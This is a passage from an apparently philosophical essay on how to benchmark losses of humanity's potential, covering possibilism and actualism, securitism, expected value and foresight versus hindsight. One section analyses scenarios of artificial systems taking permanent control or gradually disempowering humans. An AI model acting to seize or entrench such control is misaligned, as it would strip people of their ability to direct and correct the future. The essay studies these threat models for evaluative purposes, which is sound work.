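Bloc 2's benchmark depends on what bloc 1 does. If bloc 1 commits to A, the best future accessible to bloc 2 is worth 68, and bloc 2 has no shortfall whatever it does. If bloc 1 waits, bloc 2 can secure 90 by waiting too. If bloc 2 then commits to A, the whole loss of 22 is due to its decision, since bloc 1 chose its best option.

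### Human potential and the potential of successors

The widest definition of the agent includes non-human beings. Bostrom, whom Convergence Analysis quotes, explains that the concept of a biological species may not capture what we have reason to value. If our descendants evolved or modified themselves so much that they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a catastrophe.

Greaves applies the same thought to the replacement of humans by a competing species or artificial intelligence. From an impartial point of view, a takeover need not be a catastrophe if the new dominant beings have the properties that made humans special, which Greaves takes to be high intelligence and a high capacity for well-being. Even an AI without feelings might replace us without making the future less valuable, if it went on to create many other beings with good lives.

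Bostrom, Greaves and Ord draw the boundary in different places. Bostrom's phrase requires only intelligence and an origin on Earth. Greaves adds sentience, the capacity for conscious experience, when she defines catastrophe in terms of extinction. Ord includes new kinds of moral agents, and says he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. A civilisation of intelligent machines that ignored moral reasons would count as Earth-originating intelligent life for Bostrom, but might not count as part of humanity for Ord.

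"Earth-originating" can also include too much. If humans died out and another intelligent species later evolved here, the phrase would cover that species' achievements, although Bostrom says elsewhere that they would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Convergence Analysis therefore prefers to speak of humanity "or its descendants".

Where the boundary lies can reverse the verdict on a takeover. Suppose that A is the right charter, and that artificial systems take permanent control just before humanity would have chosen. The systems will impose a charter at once, and humans can do nothing about it. With the truth about the two drafts known, the best accessible futures are worth:

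| | Best future accessible to humans | Best future accessible to Earth-originating intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 100 | 100 |
| After it, if the systems will impose B | 20 | 100 |
| After it, if the systems will impose A | 100 | 100 |

If the systems will impose B, the takeover destroys four-fifths of what humans can achieve. It destroys none of what Earth-originating intelligence can achieve, because that includes what the systems can do, and they could still impose A.

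As with the dictator's resignation, a good future may be open to the systems, in the sense that they could bring it about if they wanted to, even when there is almost no chance that they will want to. Someone who uses the wide agent and still regards this takeover as a catastrophe must therefore consider what the systems are likely to do, which lowers the value to 20.

How bad a takeover would be then depends on what the systems would aim for. Becoming better at pursuing an aim gives a system no obvious reason to replace it with a better one, though optimists may expect sufficiently intelligent beings to converge on good aims. Optimists may also expect the systems' own lives to contain much of value. Systems might treat humans well because cooperation benefits them, but that reason weakens as they become much more powerful than humans.

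A different problem is that the benchmark can stay high when the agent has lost all influence over the result, because it measures how good the future can be. In the bottom row of the table, humans have lost all control, yet the best future accessible to them is still worth 100, because the systems will bring it about anyway.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) treats humanity's loss of influence as a loss in itself. It describes a future in which people keep their wealth, perhaps by owning capital or receiving a universal basic income, while human labour's share of the economy falls towards zero. AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, and eventually almost all activity might serve purposes unrelated to people. Even if nobody's quality of life fell below its current level, the paper counts this as "an enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct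 resources towards its chosen ends.

A benchmark registers that loss only if humans could have used their control to reach a better future. In the scenario from *Gradual Disempowerment* they probably could have, since a rich economy devoted to human purposes could make people far better off than they are now. In the bottom row they could not, so someone who also objects to that takeover must hold that human control has value of its own and include this value when scoring the outcomes. A world in which the systems imposed A would then be worth less than 100.

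Human control also matters for a practical reason while we don't yet know which future is best. Sharing power with artificial minds might turn out to be right, especially if they can suffer or have just claims of their own. People who are still in control can choose to share power later, once they understand what is at stake, but after a takeover they could not choose a different future.

The choice of agent must also match the zero of the value scale. Greaves uses a scale on which the value of humanity's future excludes whatever would exist without humanity. If "humanity" means only humans, this excludes a splendid machine civilisation that no longer needs them, and the future in the bottom row is worth only what the continued existence of humans adds to it. If "humanity" includes the machines, the whole civilisation counts. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid a mismatch because their definition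 of extinction allows for successors.

Loss of control can be hard to date. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans, which requires that humans have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. The paper represents influence by a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong and effective). A low number describes only the situation at the time of assessment. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules, and the paper also allows that they could keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

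Delegation that people can reverse leaves the human benchmark almost unchanged, because they can still reach a future in which they take back control. The benchmark falls when people can no longer reverse the delegation, which may happen without any single event that anyone would call a takeover. To capture the whole loss, the reference time has to be early enough that people could still have changed course.

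Each actor might also have had little power to stop the process. If any company that kept humans in charge lost its business to companies that did not, no company could have prevented the outcome by itself. Each would be in one of Parfit's flat valleys, with an individual shortfall near zero, while humanity lost most of what it could have achieved. A coalition large enough to set rules for the whole market would have a much higher benchmark than any of its members alone.

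This process may or may not happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In the version it summarises, AI systems become more capable than human experts in many connected areas, and people lose influence over the economy, culture and politics together. If progress stalled before then, people might remain necessary in enough of these areas to keep a say in the rest.

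## Deciding whether the agent's own later failures count

Once we have chosen the agent, we have to forecast what everyone else will do, but it is less clear how to treat the agent's own later actions. Most good plans take time, and the agent may not carry them through. In the charter example, waiting is worth 90 if humanity then adopts the right draft, and 18 if it adopts the wrong one. We can set the benchmark at 90 by assuming that humanity will do the best it can, or set it lower by treating humanity's possible failure as part of the situation, like a forecast of bad weather.

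### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers usually discuss this problem through the case of Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith, then publishing as Holly Goldman, devised the original in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took it up in an influential 1986 paper. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), someone asks the professor to review a graduate student's paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If the professor declines, the student gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If the professor agrees but writes nothing, the student gets no offer. The professor could agree and write the review, but after agreeing would freely choose not to write it.

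Even if possibilists and actualists agree about everything the professor is able to do, they disagree about whether "agree and write" should determine what the professor ought to do now.

Cohen and Timmerman put numbers on a similar case in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*. Alice can accept an invitation to her ex-partner's wedding and stay sober, which is worth 20, or decline and do research, which is worth 15. But if she accepted, she would get drunk and ruin the wedding, which is worth −20. The best she could achieve is 20, but the best that would actually follow from any choice she can make now is 15. If she declines, her shortfall is therefore 5 by the possibilist benchmark and 0 by the actualist one.

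### Possibilism and actualism

Possibilists, including Feldman and Zimmerman, hold that Professor Procrastinate ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to the professor over a whole life. The best argument for this view is that a bad character, such as a habit of putting things off, does not excuse the professor from a duty to help. Possibilism also preserves the natural inference that if someone ought to agree and write, then they ought to agree.

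The standard objection is that a person who acts on this duty may bring about the worst outcome. If the professor agrees, the student ends up with nothing or, in harsher versions of the case, dies. Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional duty to agree and write the review, but a conditional duty to decline, given that the professor won't write it.

Feldman gives a similar reply to the objection that a sensible friend would advise the professor to decline. The friend also ought to do the best they can, and the best advice to give may be false. Suppose a child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right. We should not tell the child to turn right, even though the child ought to do so. Likewise, a possibilist benchmark can be the correct standard for judging an agent and still be harmful as advice.

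Actualists hold that an option is only as good as what would actually happen if the agent took it. On this view, the professor should decline, because declining leads to a second-rate offer and agreeing leads to none. Goldman and Jordan Howard Sobel independently developed the first versions of the view in 1976. The best argument for it is that ignoring our predictable failures does damage. Christopher Woodard adds that most of us already think this way about our own interests. Buying a ticket seems foolish for a nervous flyer who would never board the plane, even if taking the trip would be best. Zimmerman replies that what the agent can control is what matters in both moral and prudential cases, and the flyer can board the plane.

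Critics object that actualism excuses people too easily, and sometimes even requires them to do wrong. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one today. Actualists answer that if he spares that person, ten others will in fact die.

Jackson and Pargetter soften this result by allowing different duties for different sets of options. The professor ought to decline if the options are simply to agree or to decline, but ought to agree and write if the options are whole courses of action. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they say that the right set of options "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to".

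The professor cannot both decline and agree to write, so this view may seem to make some wrongdoing unavoidable. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) gives Jackson and Pargetter's reply that the duty to decline exists only because the professor would not write after agreeing. If the professor did agree and write, the duty to decline would disappear, and the professor would have done everything required. This reply requires Jackson and Pargetter to give up the inference from "ought to agree and write" to "ought to agree".

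### Securitism and hybrid views

Douglas Portmore's securitism counts a course of action as an option only if the agent can secure it now. Roughly, the agent must be able to form an intention now, without holding any unreasonable attitudes, that would lead them to follow the whole course. If no resolution the professor makes today would lead to a review, the professor should decline. But suppose the professor would write the review after sincerely deciding to agree and write it, but that if the professor agreed, it would be as a false promise. Simple actualism still implies that the professor should decline, since agreeing would lead to no review. Securitism implies that the professor should sincerely decide to agree and write.

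Securitism has the advantage of not excusing failures that the agent can prevent now, but it faces the objection that it still excuses failures that come from future bad character. Jacob Ross gives the example of Sally, who has an excellent character now but will be corrupted through no fault of her own. Whatever she intends today, she will kill at least one person five years from now, although she will be able to refrain from killing anyone when the time comes. Portmore's securitism permits her, as of today, to kill one person five years from now, but forbids it when the day arrives. Securitists can reply that nothing Sally does today can secure the better result, so she has to plan around her future conduct as she would around someone else's.

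An agent can secure a plan without yet knowing all its steps. In Portmore's example, a student may be able to secure a doctorate now, even though they cannot yet intend to write about an idea they have not studied. Humanity is in a similar position with the charter. It cannot yet intend to adopt the right draft by name, but it can resolve to find out which draft is right and adopt it. The question is whether that resolution would last.

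Hybrid views use two standards. Timmerman and Cohen (2016), in *Moral Obligations*, defend two such views, each with one moral "ought" that follows possibilist judgements and another that follows actualist or securitist ones. These views are attractive because they let us advise the professor to decline and still criticise the professor for not being someone who would agree and write. An obvious objection is that a person who asks what to do wants one answer. A defender can reply that only one of the two "oughts" is meant to guide action.

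That objection has less force against benchmarks, because benchmarks are measures, and we can report two for the same decision. Michael McKinsey goes further and recognises a series of duties. Suppose Ben can press no button and kill nobody, or press one of three buttons, which kill one, two and three people respectively. If he presses the third, he violates a duty to press none, a lesser duty to press the first, and a still lesser duty to press the second. Counting the violated duties ranks his choice but doesn't measure how bad it was. On a value scale, we can also compare the result with each better alternative.

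### The charter when humanity might choose badly

Let r be the probability that humanity adopts the right draft after waiting, and assume that r is the same whichever draft is right. Waiting is then worth

90r + 18(1 − r) = 18 + 72r.

If r is 60 per cent, waiting is worth 18 + 43.2 = 61.2, which is less than the 68 from committing to A now. The two options are equally good when 18 + 72r = 68, which gives r = 50/72, or about 69 per cent. Humanity should wait only if its chance of acting on what it learns is higher than that.

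At 60 per cent, the knowledge gained by waiting is worthless. Humanity already has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right draft if it commits to A today, so waiting loses a tenth of the value without improving the odds. The rate must reach about 69 per cent to make up for the delay.

The possibilist benchmark is still 90, because humanity can wait and then adopt the right draft. The actualist benchmark, which takes into account the probability of failure, is 68.

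| | Expected value | Shortfall from 90 | Shortfall from 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to A now | 68 | 22 | 0 |
| Wait, with a 60% chance of choosing well | 61.2 | 28.8 | 6.8 |

Possibilists and actualists disagree here only about the decision to wait. Possibilists regard it as the right start to the best plan and would attribute the expected loss of 28.8 to the later choice, while actualists regard it as a mistake that loses 6.8. Once humanity has waited and learned that A is right, both agree that it should adopt A, and that adopting B would fall short by 72.

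Unlike the possibilist benchmark, the actualist one is not an upper limit. If humanity waits and happens to choose well, it reaches 90, which is 22 above the actualist benchmark. The actualist benchmark also makes an unreliable agent look better, which illustrates the objection about excusing bad character. If humanity had a 95 per cent chance of choosing well, waiting would be worth 86.4, and committing to A would fall short by 18.4. At 60 per cent, the same commitment has no shortfall. A critic who wants to include the loss from humanity's unreliability should therefore use 90, while an adviser who can do nothing about that unreliability should use 68.

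The break-even rate also helps explain why people's intuitions about these cases vary. *Probabilism* describes Stella, a doctor who can cure Bob with two injections but might not give the second. The first injection alone would harm him, and with neither he would stay ill. It seems that Stella should give neither if the first alone would kill him, but that she should start the treatment if his illness will kill him tomorrow anyway.

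In general, if the best result is worth B, the safe option S and the worst result W, starting is better when the chance of following through is above (S − W)/(B − W). This threshold rises from 0 to 100 per cent as S rises from W to B. For Alice's wedding it is 35/40, or 87.5 per cent, so she needs to be more reliable than humanity does with its charter.

*Probabilism* defends using such probabilities with an argument about free will. If Stella is free to give or withhold the second injection, nothing settles which she will do until she does it. Before then, there is only a probability that she will give it, and no fact about whether she would. People who reject this account of freedom can still use the formula, because someone forecasting a free choice rarely knows more than a probability.

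### When a later generation makes the mistake

Suppose it takes two hundred years to learn which draft is right, so that everyone who decides to wait will be dead when their descendants choose. If the agent is only the present generation, the later choice belongs to other people, so even a possibilist should forecast it. At a rate of 60 per cent, possibilists and actualists then both get 68. If the agent is humanity across all generations, the later choice is the agent's own, and the two sides disagree again.

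The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one of the main ideas behind securitism is that we should treat the parts of our own future that we cannot secure as we treat other people's futures. A securitist who uses the present generation's powers therefore needs to decide whether anything we do now would prevent our descendants' failures, but not whether those failures are "ours".

The present generation has some influence over r, because it can found schools, keep records of the evidence, and design institutions that make it hard for a faction to impose the wrong draft. If these measures raised r from 60 to 90 per cent but subtracted 5 points from the value of waiting, waiting would be worth 18 + 64.8 − 5 = 77.8. This would become the present generation's benchmark, and committing to A at once would fall short of it by 9.8.

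Weaker influence may be worth nothing. Raising the rate from 60 to 65 per cent makes waiting worth 64.8 before any costs, which is still less than 68. Above the break-even rate, each further percentage point adds 0.72 points. So a small improvement in our descendants' judgement is valuable only if they could already be trusted, or nearly trusted, with the choice.

A possibilist benchmark for humanity across all generations leaves out the value of such measures. On that benchmark, waiting is already worth 90, so the 5 points given up for institutions are a pure loss. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson raise a similar objection to possibilism with the case of Apathetic Andy. Andy can play video games or read the philosopher Peter Singer tonight, and he can give money to charity tomorrow either way. The two plans are equally good, so possibilism permits him to play games. But he will give the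 money only if he reads Singer first. Humanity would make the same mistake if it waited without preparing its descendants, on the grounds that they could in principle choose well without help.

Full control over a later generation would be worth more than influence. If the present generation could guarantee that its descendants adopted the right draft, waiting would be worth 90 points, minus whatever it gave up to secure the guarantee. It should be willing to give up as much as 22 points, since committing to A instead is worth 68. But a law requiring people to adopt "whichever draft proves right" cannot provide such control by itself, because somebody in two hundred years must still decide what the evidence shows and might be mistaken or corrupt.

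Committing to A now removes the later generation's choice, so our descendants can't choose badly, but they also can't correct our mistakes. The comparison between 68 and 61.2 therefore depends on estimates of how likely we are to be right today and how likely our descendants are to choose well. People who expect our descendants to be wiser will favour waiting, but they need evidence that this wisdom will determine the choice.

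### Expected value under the best policy

In an endnote, Ord considers measuring humanity's potential by the value of the best future still open to it. To account for how difficult each future would be to achieve, he also suggests "the expected value of our future assuming we followed the best possible policy", which disregards humanity's later mistakes. A policy is a complete plan for what an agent does at each later point, given what it knows by then.

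In the charter example, the best future open at the start is worth 100, but the best policy, waiting and then adopting whichever draft proves right, is worth 90. The value of the best policy therefore reflects ignorance and bad luck but not poor choices. This measure is possibilism applied to humanity as a whole, with expected values in place of known outcomes. Zimmerman defends a version of possibilism for individuals that also uses expected value.

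Greaves objects that this measure leaves out some of the catastrophes people fear most. A permanent global dictatorship is frightening largely because we don't expect humanity to follow anything like the best policy. If we assume it will, she argues, the effect is "simply to exclude these scenarios that in fact we wish to include".

The force of the objection depends partly on when the policy starts. If it starts before the takeover and covers everyone, humanity never lets the dictatorship arise, or its would-be rulers never seize power. Potential is then equally high whether a coup is likely or almost impossible, so it doesn't measure the danger. But we can still identify an event that destroys potential by measuring potential before the event and again afterwards, the second time with a new policy that starts from the world as it is after the event.

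This answers the objection for mistakes that nobody can undo. Adopting the wrong charter lowers the value of the best policy still available from 90 to 20. That destroys more than three-quarters of humanity's potential, even though the original best policy would have avoided the mistake.

A dictatorship is a harder case. Suppose, as before, that the future is worth 100 if the regime falls and 10 if it lasts. If "humanity" includes the rulers, its potential is still 100 after the takeover, because they could always give up power. Starting the policy later therefore doesn't answer Greaves's objection.

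We could instead assign the policy only to people outside the regime and forecast what its rulers will do. If the best-organised revolt has only a 1 per cent chance of success, the outsiders' best policy is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. Suppose also that the coup had an even chance of success whatever the outsiders did, and that the future would have been worth 100 if the coup had failed. The outsiders' potential just before the coup was then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10.9 = 55.45. The takeover reduces that potential by about four-fifths, so it now counts as a catastrophe.

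For a fair comparison, the policy has to belong to the same people before and after the takeover. If we measured all of humanity beforehand and only the outsiders afterwards, part of the fall could come from leaving people out. But before the coup we may not know who will end up inside the regime, so this restriction works better for judging a known takeover than for assessing the risk of one.

It also doesn't help when the outsiders could free themselves but won't. Suppose a revolt by everyone at once would have an 80 per cent chance of success, but the chance that everyone will revolt together is only 1.25 per cent. The overall chance of escape is again 1 per cent, so the expected value of the future is 10.9. But the outsiders' best policy is to revolt together, which is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82. On this measure most of their potential remains, although they will almost certainly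 spend the rest of history under the regime. Greaves's objection still holds in this case, because the outsiders' own probable failure to revolt together keeps the future bad.

Some bad futures involve no outsiders. A civilisation might settle into habits that everyone could change but almost nobody wants to. If reform would lead to a future worth 100 and has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the expected value is again 10.9. The best-policy measure gives a potential of 100 and a shortfall of 89.1, which reasonably describes a civilisation wasting an opportunity it still has. But to measure the harm done by an event that caused those habits, we also have to count how it changed what people are likely to do.

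## Choosing between foresight and hindsight

The value of the best policy depends on what the agent knows when it acts. In the charter example, humanity could reach 100 straight away by adopting the right draft, but only if it knew or correctly guessed which draft that was. Anyone who sets a benchmark must therefore decide how much the imagined best agent knows.

Two other kinds of knowledge also matter. The evaluator needs probabilities to score uncertain prospects, and these may differ from the agent's. The agent also needs moral knowledge, since they might know everything an action would cause without knowing which results are morally good. A benchmark can assume a lot of one kind of knowledge and very little of another.

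### The locked safe

Suppose a safe contains something worth 100 and opens only with the right six-digit number. Anyone can dial any number, but the safe locks for good after one wrong attempt. A person who doesn't know the number can open the safe in the sense that they are physically able to dial it. In another sense they can't, because they have no way to tell which of the million possible numbers is right.

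Feldman defines accessible worlds using the first sense. The person can bring about the world in which they dial the right number, so the best accessible future is worth 100. Mullen (2018), in a doctoral thesis on decision theory, instead defines options from the agent's own perspective. An agent's options are typically the decisions they are certain they can make. On this account, the person can decide to dial 482913 but cannot decide to open the safe.

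We can also keep Feldman's notion of access and restrict the agent to policies, which can make an action depend only on what the agent knows at the time. Someone who doesn't know the number can follow the policy "Dial 482913" but not "Dial the right number". Dialing 482913 has a one-in-a-million chance of success, so it is worth only 0.0001. If a locksmith would open the safe for a tenth of its contents, hiring the locksmith is the best policy and is worth 90.

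### What perfect information is worth

Let V(a, s) be the value of action a if the unknown facts turn out to be s. An agent who learns the facts before acting can always expect at least as much value as one who must act first:

E[max<sub>a</sub> V(a, s)] ≥ max<sub>a</sub> E[V(a, s)]

The left side is the average result for an agent who learns s and then picks the best action for it. The right side is the highest average result from a single action chosen without knowing s. Whatever s turns out to be, the informed agent does at least as well as any action chosen in advance, so its average is at least as high. The gap is the expected value of perfect information, which is the most the agent should give up to learn s before choosing.

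In the charter example, if humanity knew which draft was right, it would commit to that draft at once and reach 100 in either case. If it knows only the probabilities and cannot wait, its best choice is to commit to A, which has an expected value of 68, so perfect information is worth 32. If it can wait, it will learn the same information later and can secure 90, so having perfect information at the start is worth only 10, the amount lost by waiting.

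Partial information gives benchmarks between these figures. Suppose a free study would identify the right draft 80 per cent of the time, whichever draft that is. Following its advice would be worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, or 16 more than committing to A without it. But if humanity can wait, the study adds no value. Even if the study favoured A, the probability that A is right would be about 86 per cent, and committing to it would be worth about 89, slightly less than the 90 from waiting.

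All these figures depend on the agent acting on what it learns. If humanity would adopt the right draft only 60 per cent of the time even after learning which one it was, free knowledge would be worth nothing, because committing to A now offers the same odds.

### Separating mistakes from luck

A single good result doesn't show that the agent chose well, because luck can raise an outcome above the foresight benchmark. If humanity commits to A at once and A is right, it reaches 100, which is 10 above the foresight benchmark of 90. But committing was still a poor decision, because its expected value was 22 lower than that of waiting and then choosing well. Luck can't raise an outcome above the hindsight benchmark, and no policy can exceed the foresight benchmark on average if the probabilities are right.

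We can divide a shortfall measured in hindsight into what the agent lost through ignorance, through a mistaken choice and through luck. If humanity commits to B at once, the division is:

| | A was right | B was right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance (100 − 90) | 10 | 10 |
| Mistaken choice (90 − 52) | 38 | 38 |
| Luck (52 minus the outcome) | 32 | −48 |
| Shortfall in hindsight | 80 | 0 |

The loss from luck averages zero, since 0.6 × 32 = 0.4 × 48. The loss from the mistake is 38 in both columns, even though B turned out well in one of them.

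Comparing an outcome directly with a foresight benchmark mixes these parts. When A was right, the difference is 90 − 20 = 70, which combines the mistake with the bad luck and leaves out the loss from ignorance. If humanity waits, learns that A is right and adopts B anyway, it loses 82 points, none of them because of luck. Ten are lost because humanity started in ignorance, and the other 72 because of its mistake.

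### The drug case and the miners

Moral philosophers have a related dispute about whether people's obligations depend on the facts, on their beliefs or on their evidence. On what Zimmerman calls the Objective View in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), a person ought to choose the option that is in fact best. On the Subjective View, they ought to choose the one they believe is best, and on the Prospective View, which Zimmerman defends, the one with the best prospects on the evidence. Zimmerman first defines the option with the best prospects as the one that is probably best, and later as the one with the greatest expected value.

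In one of Zimmerman's cases, a doctor called Jill must choose between three drugs for John's skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best, but Jill believes B would be, and her evidence favours C, so on each view she ought to give a different drug. Some philosophers would reply that "ought" has three senses and that all three answers are correct. Zimmerman objects that this reply would not help Jill, who can give only one drug and wants to know which.

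A second version of the case is more important for benchmarks. Regan devised its structure, and Jackson turned it into a choice between drugs. This time Jill knows that B will partly cure John. One of the other two drugs will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she has no idea which is which. Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, reports the values Zimmerman gives the outcomes, with permanent illness at 0:

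| | A cures, C kills (0.5) | C cures, A kills (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Perfect information would be worth 10 to Jill, the difference between a complete and a partial cure. Without it, a conscientious doctor would give B, although she knows that one of the other drugs would be better. Zimmerman uses this case against the Objective View. He argues that a conscientious person never deliberately does what they believe is wrong, but if the Objective View were true, a conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give B knowing that it was wrong.

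*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) discusses a case with the same structure. Ten miners are together in shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. Rescuers have enough sandbags to keep floodwater out of one shaft. If they block the right shaft, all ten miners live, and if they block the wrong one, all ten die. If they block neither, the water divides and one miner dies. At even odds, blocking either shaft saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine. Knowing where the miners were would let the rescuers save one more. Blocking a shaft is better than blocking neither only if the rescuers are more than 90 per cent sure that the miners are in it.

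The case also creates a puzzle in logic. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, they ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, yet they ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that the rule for inferring Q from "if P, then Q" and P is not always valid. They reject an obvious alternative explanation, that "ought" changes its meaning partway through the argument. Someone setting a benchmark can avoid the puzzle by stating what the rescuers know. The benchmark is ten lives if they know where the miners are, and nine if they don't.

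Waiting in the charter example is like choosing drug B or blocking neither shaft. It is certain not to be the best option in hindsight, but it is still the most sensible choice. An agent who decides perfectly in such cases will always fall short of the hindsight benchmark, so falling short of it is not evidence of a mistake.

### Objections to the Prospective View

Graham defends the Objective View in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (2021). In the main example, Chen can flip a light switch to help someone look for a wallet. All her evidence indicates that this is harmless, but the switch will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. Objectivists hold that flipping it would be wrong, though Chen would not be to blame. They can even accept that she would be to blame for refusing, since as far as she knows she would be withholding help for no reason.

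Graham also answers the drug case by arguing that a conscientious person cares how wrong an action is, so Jill may knowingly do something slightly wrong to avoid the risk of killing John. If so, the Objective View is consistent with what a good doctor would do.

One of Smith's two objections to Zimmerman's argument uses a case in which Jill is 99.998 per cent confident that the Objective View is true, and therefore that giving B is wrong. She should still give B. Zimmerman allows that a conscientious person may take such a risk, but not that they may do what they are certain is wrong. Smith sees no reason why the tiny difference between Jill's confidence and certainty should matter so much.

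Smith also objects that Zimmerman's argument would count against the Prospective View itself. In the example, Harry is a doctor treating a patient with a tremor. If he does nothing, she may lose the use of a foot. If he gives her either of two treatments, she may lose the use of a hand. Harry doesn't know how likely these outcomes are, but a reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. The worst possible results are −30 for doing nothing and −110 and −160 for the treatments. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor in Harry's position would do nothing, knowing that the Prospective View forbids it. By Zimmerman's reasoning, we should then replace the Prospective View with a rule to avoid the worst possible loss. Smith finds this conclusion absurd and infers that the argument is faulty.

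Zimmerman changed the view in response. In *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (2014), obligations depend only on the justified degrees of belief the agent has actually formed, not on everything the agent's evidence supports. Harry hasn't worked out the probabilities, so they don't affect what he ought to do.

The book's reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds several of the consequences hard to accept. If you borrow a book and forget that you promised to return it, you may no longer have a duty to return it. If you think harder about the same evidence, you acquire a new obligation rather than discover an existing one. And if a wise adviser tells you what you should do, any answer will be true, because your justified beliefs will change to fit it.

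Expected value may also be less practical than it looks. Utilitarians often adopt it to answer the complaint that nobody can know which act will have the best results, but Feldman argues that this answer is unconvincing. Jill's case is easy because it comes with a table, but in most real decisions nobody has listed the outcomes or knows their probabilities.

Hindsight has its own difficulty, because it requires us to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The charter table states these results, but in history we can observe only what followed from the choices people made. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that such comparisons of consequences have a secure foundation, and considers using probabilities to repair them. A historian can offer only a range of possibilities for what a different decision in 1914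 would have led to, so even a hindsight benchmark usually includes some forecasting.

*What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), an essay by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, suggests that the two sides may hardly disagree. A conscientious person ultimately cares about objective outcomes, such as whether John recovers, but the sensible way to pursue good outcomes is to choose the option with the best prospects on the evidence. The same division works well for benchmarks, with hindsight measuring how much value people lost and foresight measuring how well they chose.

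Chappell also points out that advisers use whatever evidence they have. A fully informed bystander would tell Jill to give drug A, and one who knew a little more than Jill would recommend whatever had the highest expected value on that evidence. Likewise, if humanity's adviser has evidence that makes A 95% likely to be right, committing to A has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 96, more than the 90 from waiting. The adviser should then recommend committing at once, although waiting was sensible given what humanity knew before.

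### Ignorance that the agent could have avoided

An agent can lower a foresight benchmark by staying ignorant. Suppose humanity destroys the archives it would need to find out which draft is right. Waiting becomes pointless, so the best policy is now to commit to A, and the benchmark falls from 90 to 68. If humanity then commits to A, it has no shortfall.

Chappell describes a similar problem with aiming to avoid acting wrongly. Morality demands less of people who are capable of less, so someone could achieve this aim by making themselves incompetent. No conscientious person would want to do that. Chappell concludes that a conscientious person must care about how good their actions are, not just whether they meet morality's demands.

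As with any destroyed option, the remedy is to set the reference time earlier, but the benchmark must also count learning among the agent's options. If the reference time is before humanity destroyed the archives, the benchmark is 90, and destroying them and then committing to A falls short by 22. A less dramatic failure, such as never funding the research, produces the same shortfall if it leaves humanity just as ignorant.

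### Moral knowledge

So far, calling a draft "right" has meant only that the world would go better under it. People might be unsure which draft is right because they don't know what each would cause. Or they might know exactly what each would cause but be unsure which outcome would be better. For example, draft A might lead to a huge population of happy people and draft B to a small population of even happier ones.

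*Ignorance and Moral Obligation* treats uncertainty about values in the same way as uncertainty about outcomes. The reviewer illustrates this with another version of Jill's choice. Drug B is still a partial cure, and A and C would both cure John completely. But to make A Jill must kill a dog, and to make C she must destroy the last examples of an unremarkable lichen. Her guru tells her that one of these acts would sacrifice something immensely important, but not which one. A conscientious doctor would again give B. Zimmerman's view has this result because it averages over possible values as well as possible outcomes. If a cure is worth 50 when Jill sacrifices nothing important and −100 when she sacrifices something important, then at even odds A and C each have an expected value of −25, as before.

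This kind of averaging requires a common scale for different moral views, and the choice of scale is controversial. Forethought notes that some plausible methods for handling moral uncertainty give great weight to both the best and the worst possibilities, while others give weight mainly to the worst. These methods can therefore lead to different choices.

Suppose the choice between the charters is a moral question of this kind. If moral inquiry would settle it in time, humanity can wait and reach 90. If no amount of inquiry would settle it, humanity would be no wiser after waiting, and adopting A later would be worth only 0.9 × 68 = 61.2. The best policy is then to commit to A now for 68. An imagined agent who already knew the moral truth would reach 100, so the gap of 32 measures ignorance that nobody could cure. A critic can still call the gap a loss, but it isn't an opportunity that humanity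 failed to use.

Moral errors can destroy as much value as factual ones. Forethought gives the example of future decision-makers who value later benefits less simply because they come later. Suppose civilisation could last for a million equally good years, and its leaders discount each successive year by 2 per cent. To them, everything after the first 500 years is worth about 1/20,000 of the total. They would let civilisation end after 500 years if that made those 500 years better by slightly more than this fraction. If the discounting is a mistake, they would destroy 99.95 per cent of the value while believing they had made a small improvement.

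### Judging past generations

Forethought observes that since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and rigid social ranks. Often it was not obvious at the time that these practices were wrong, even to their victims. How far such a society fell short depends heavily on whether we judge it by moral knowledge its members lacked.

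On the Objective View, people who kept slaves acted wrongly whatever they believed, although some may have been less blameworthy than others. The Subjective View implies that those who sincerely believed slavery was best did nothing wrong by keeping slaves, which is a strong reason to reject that view.

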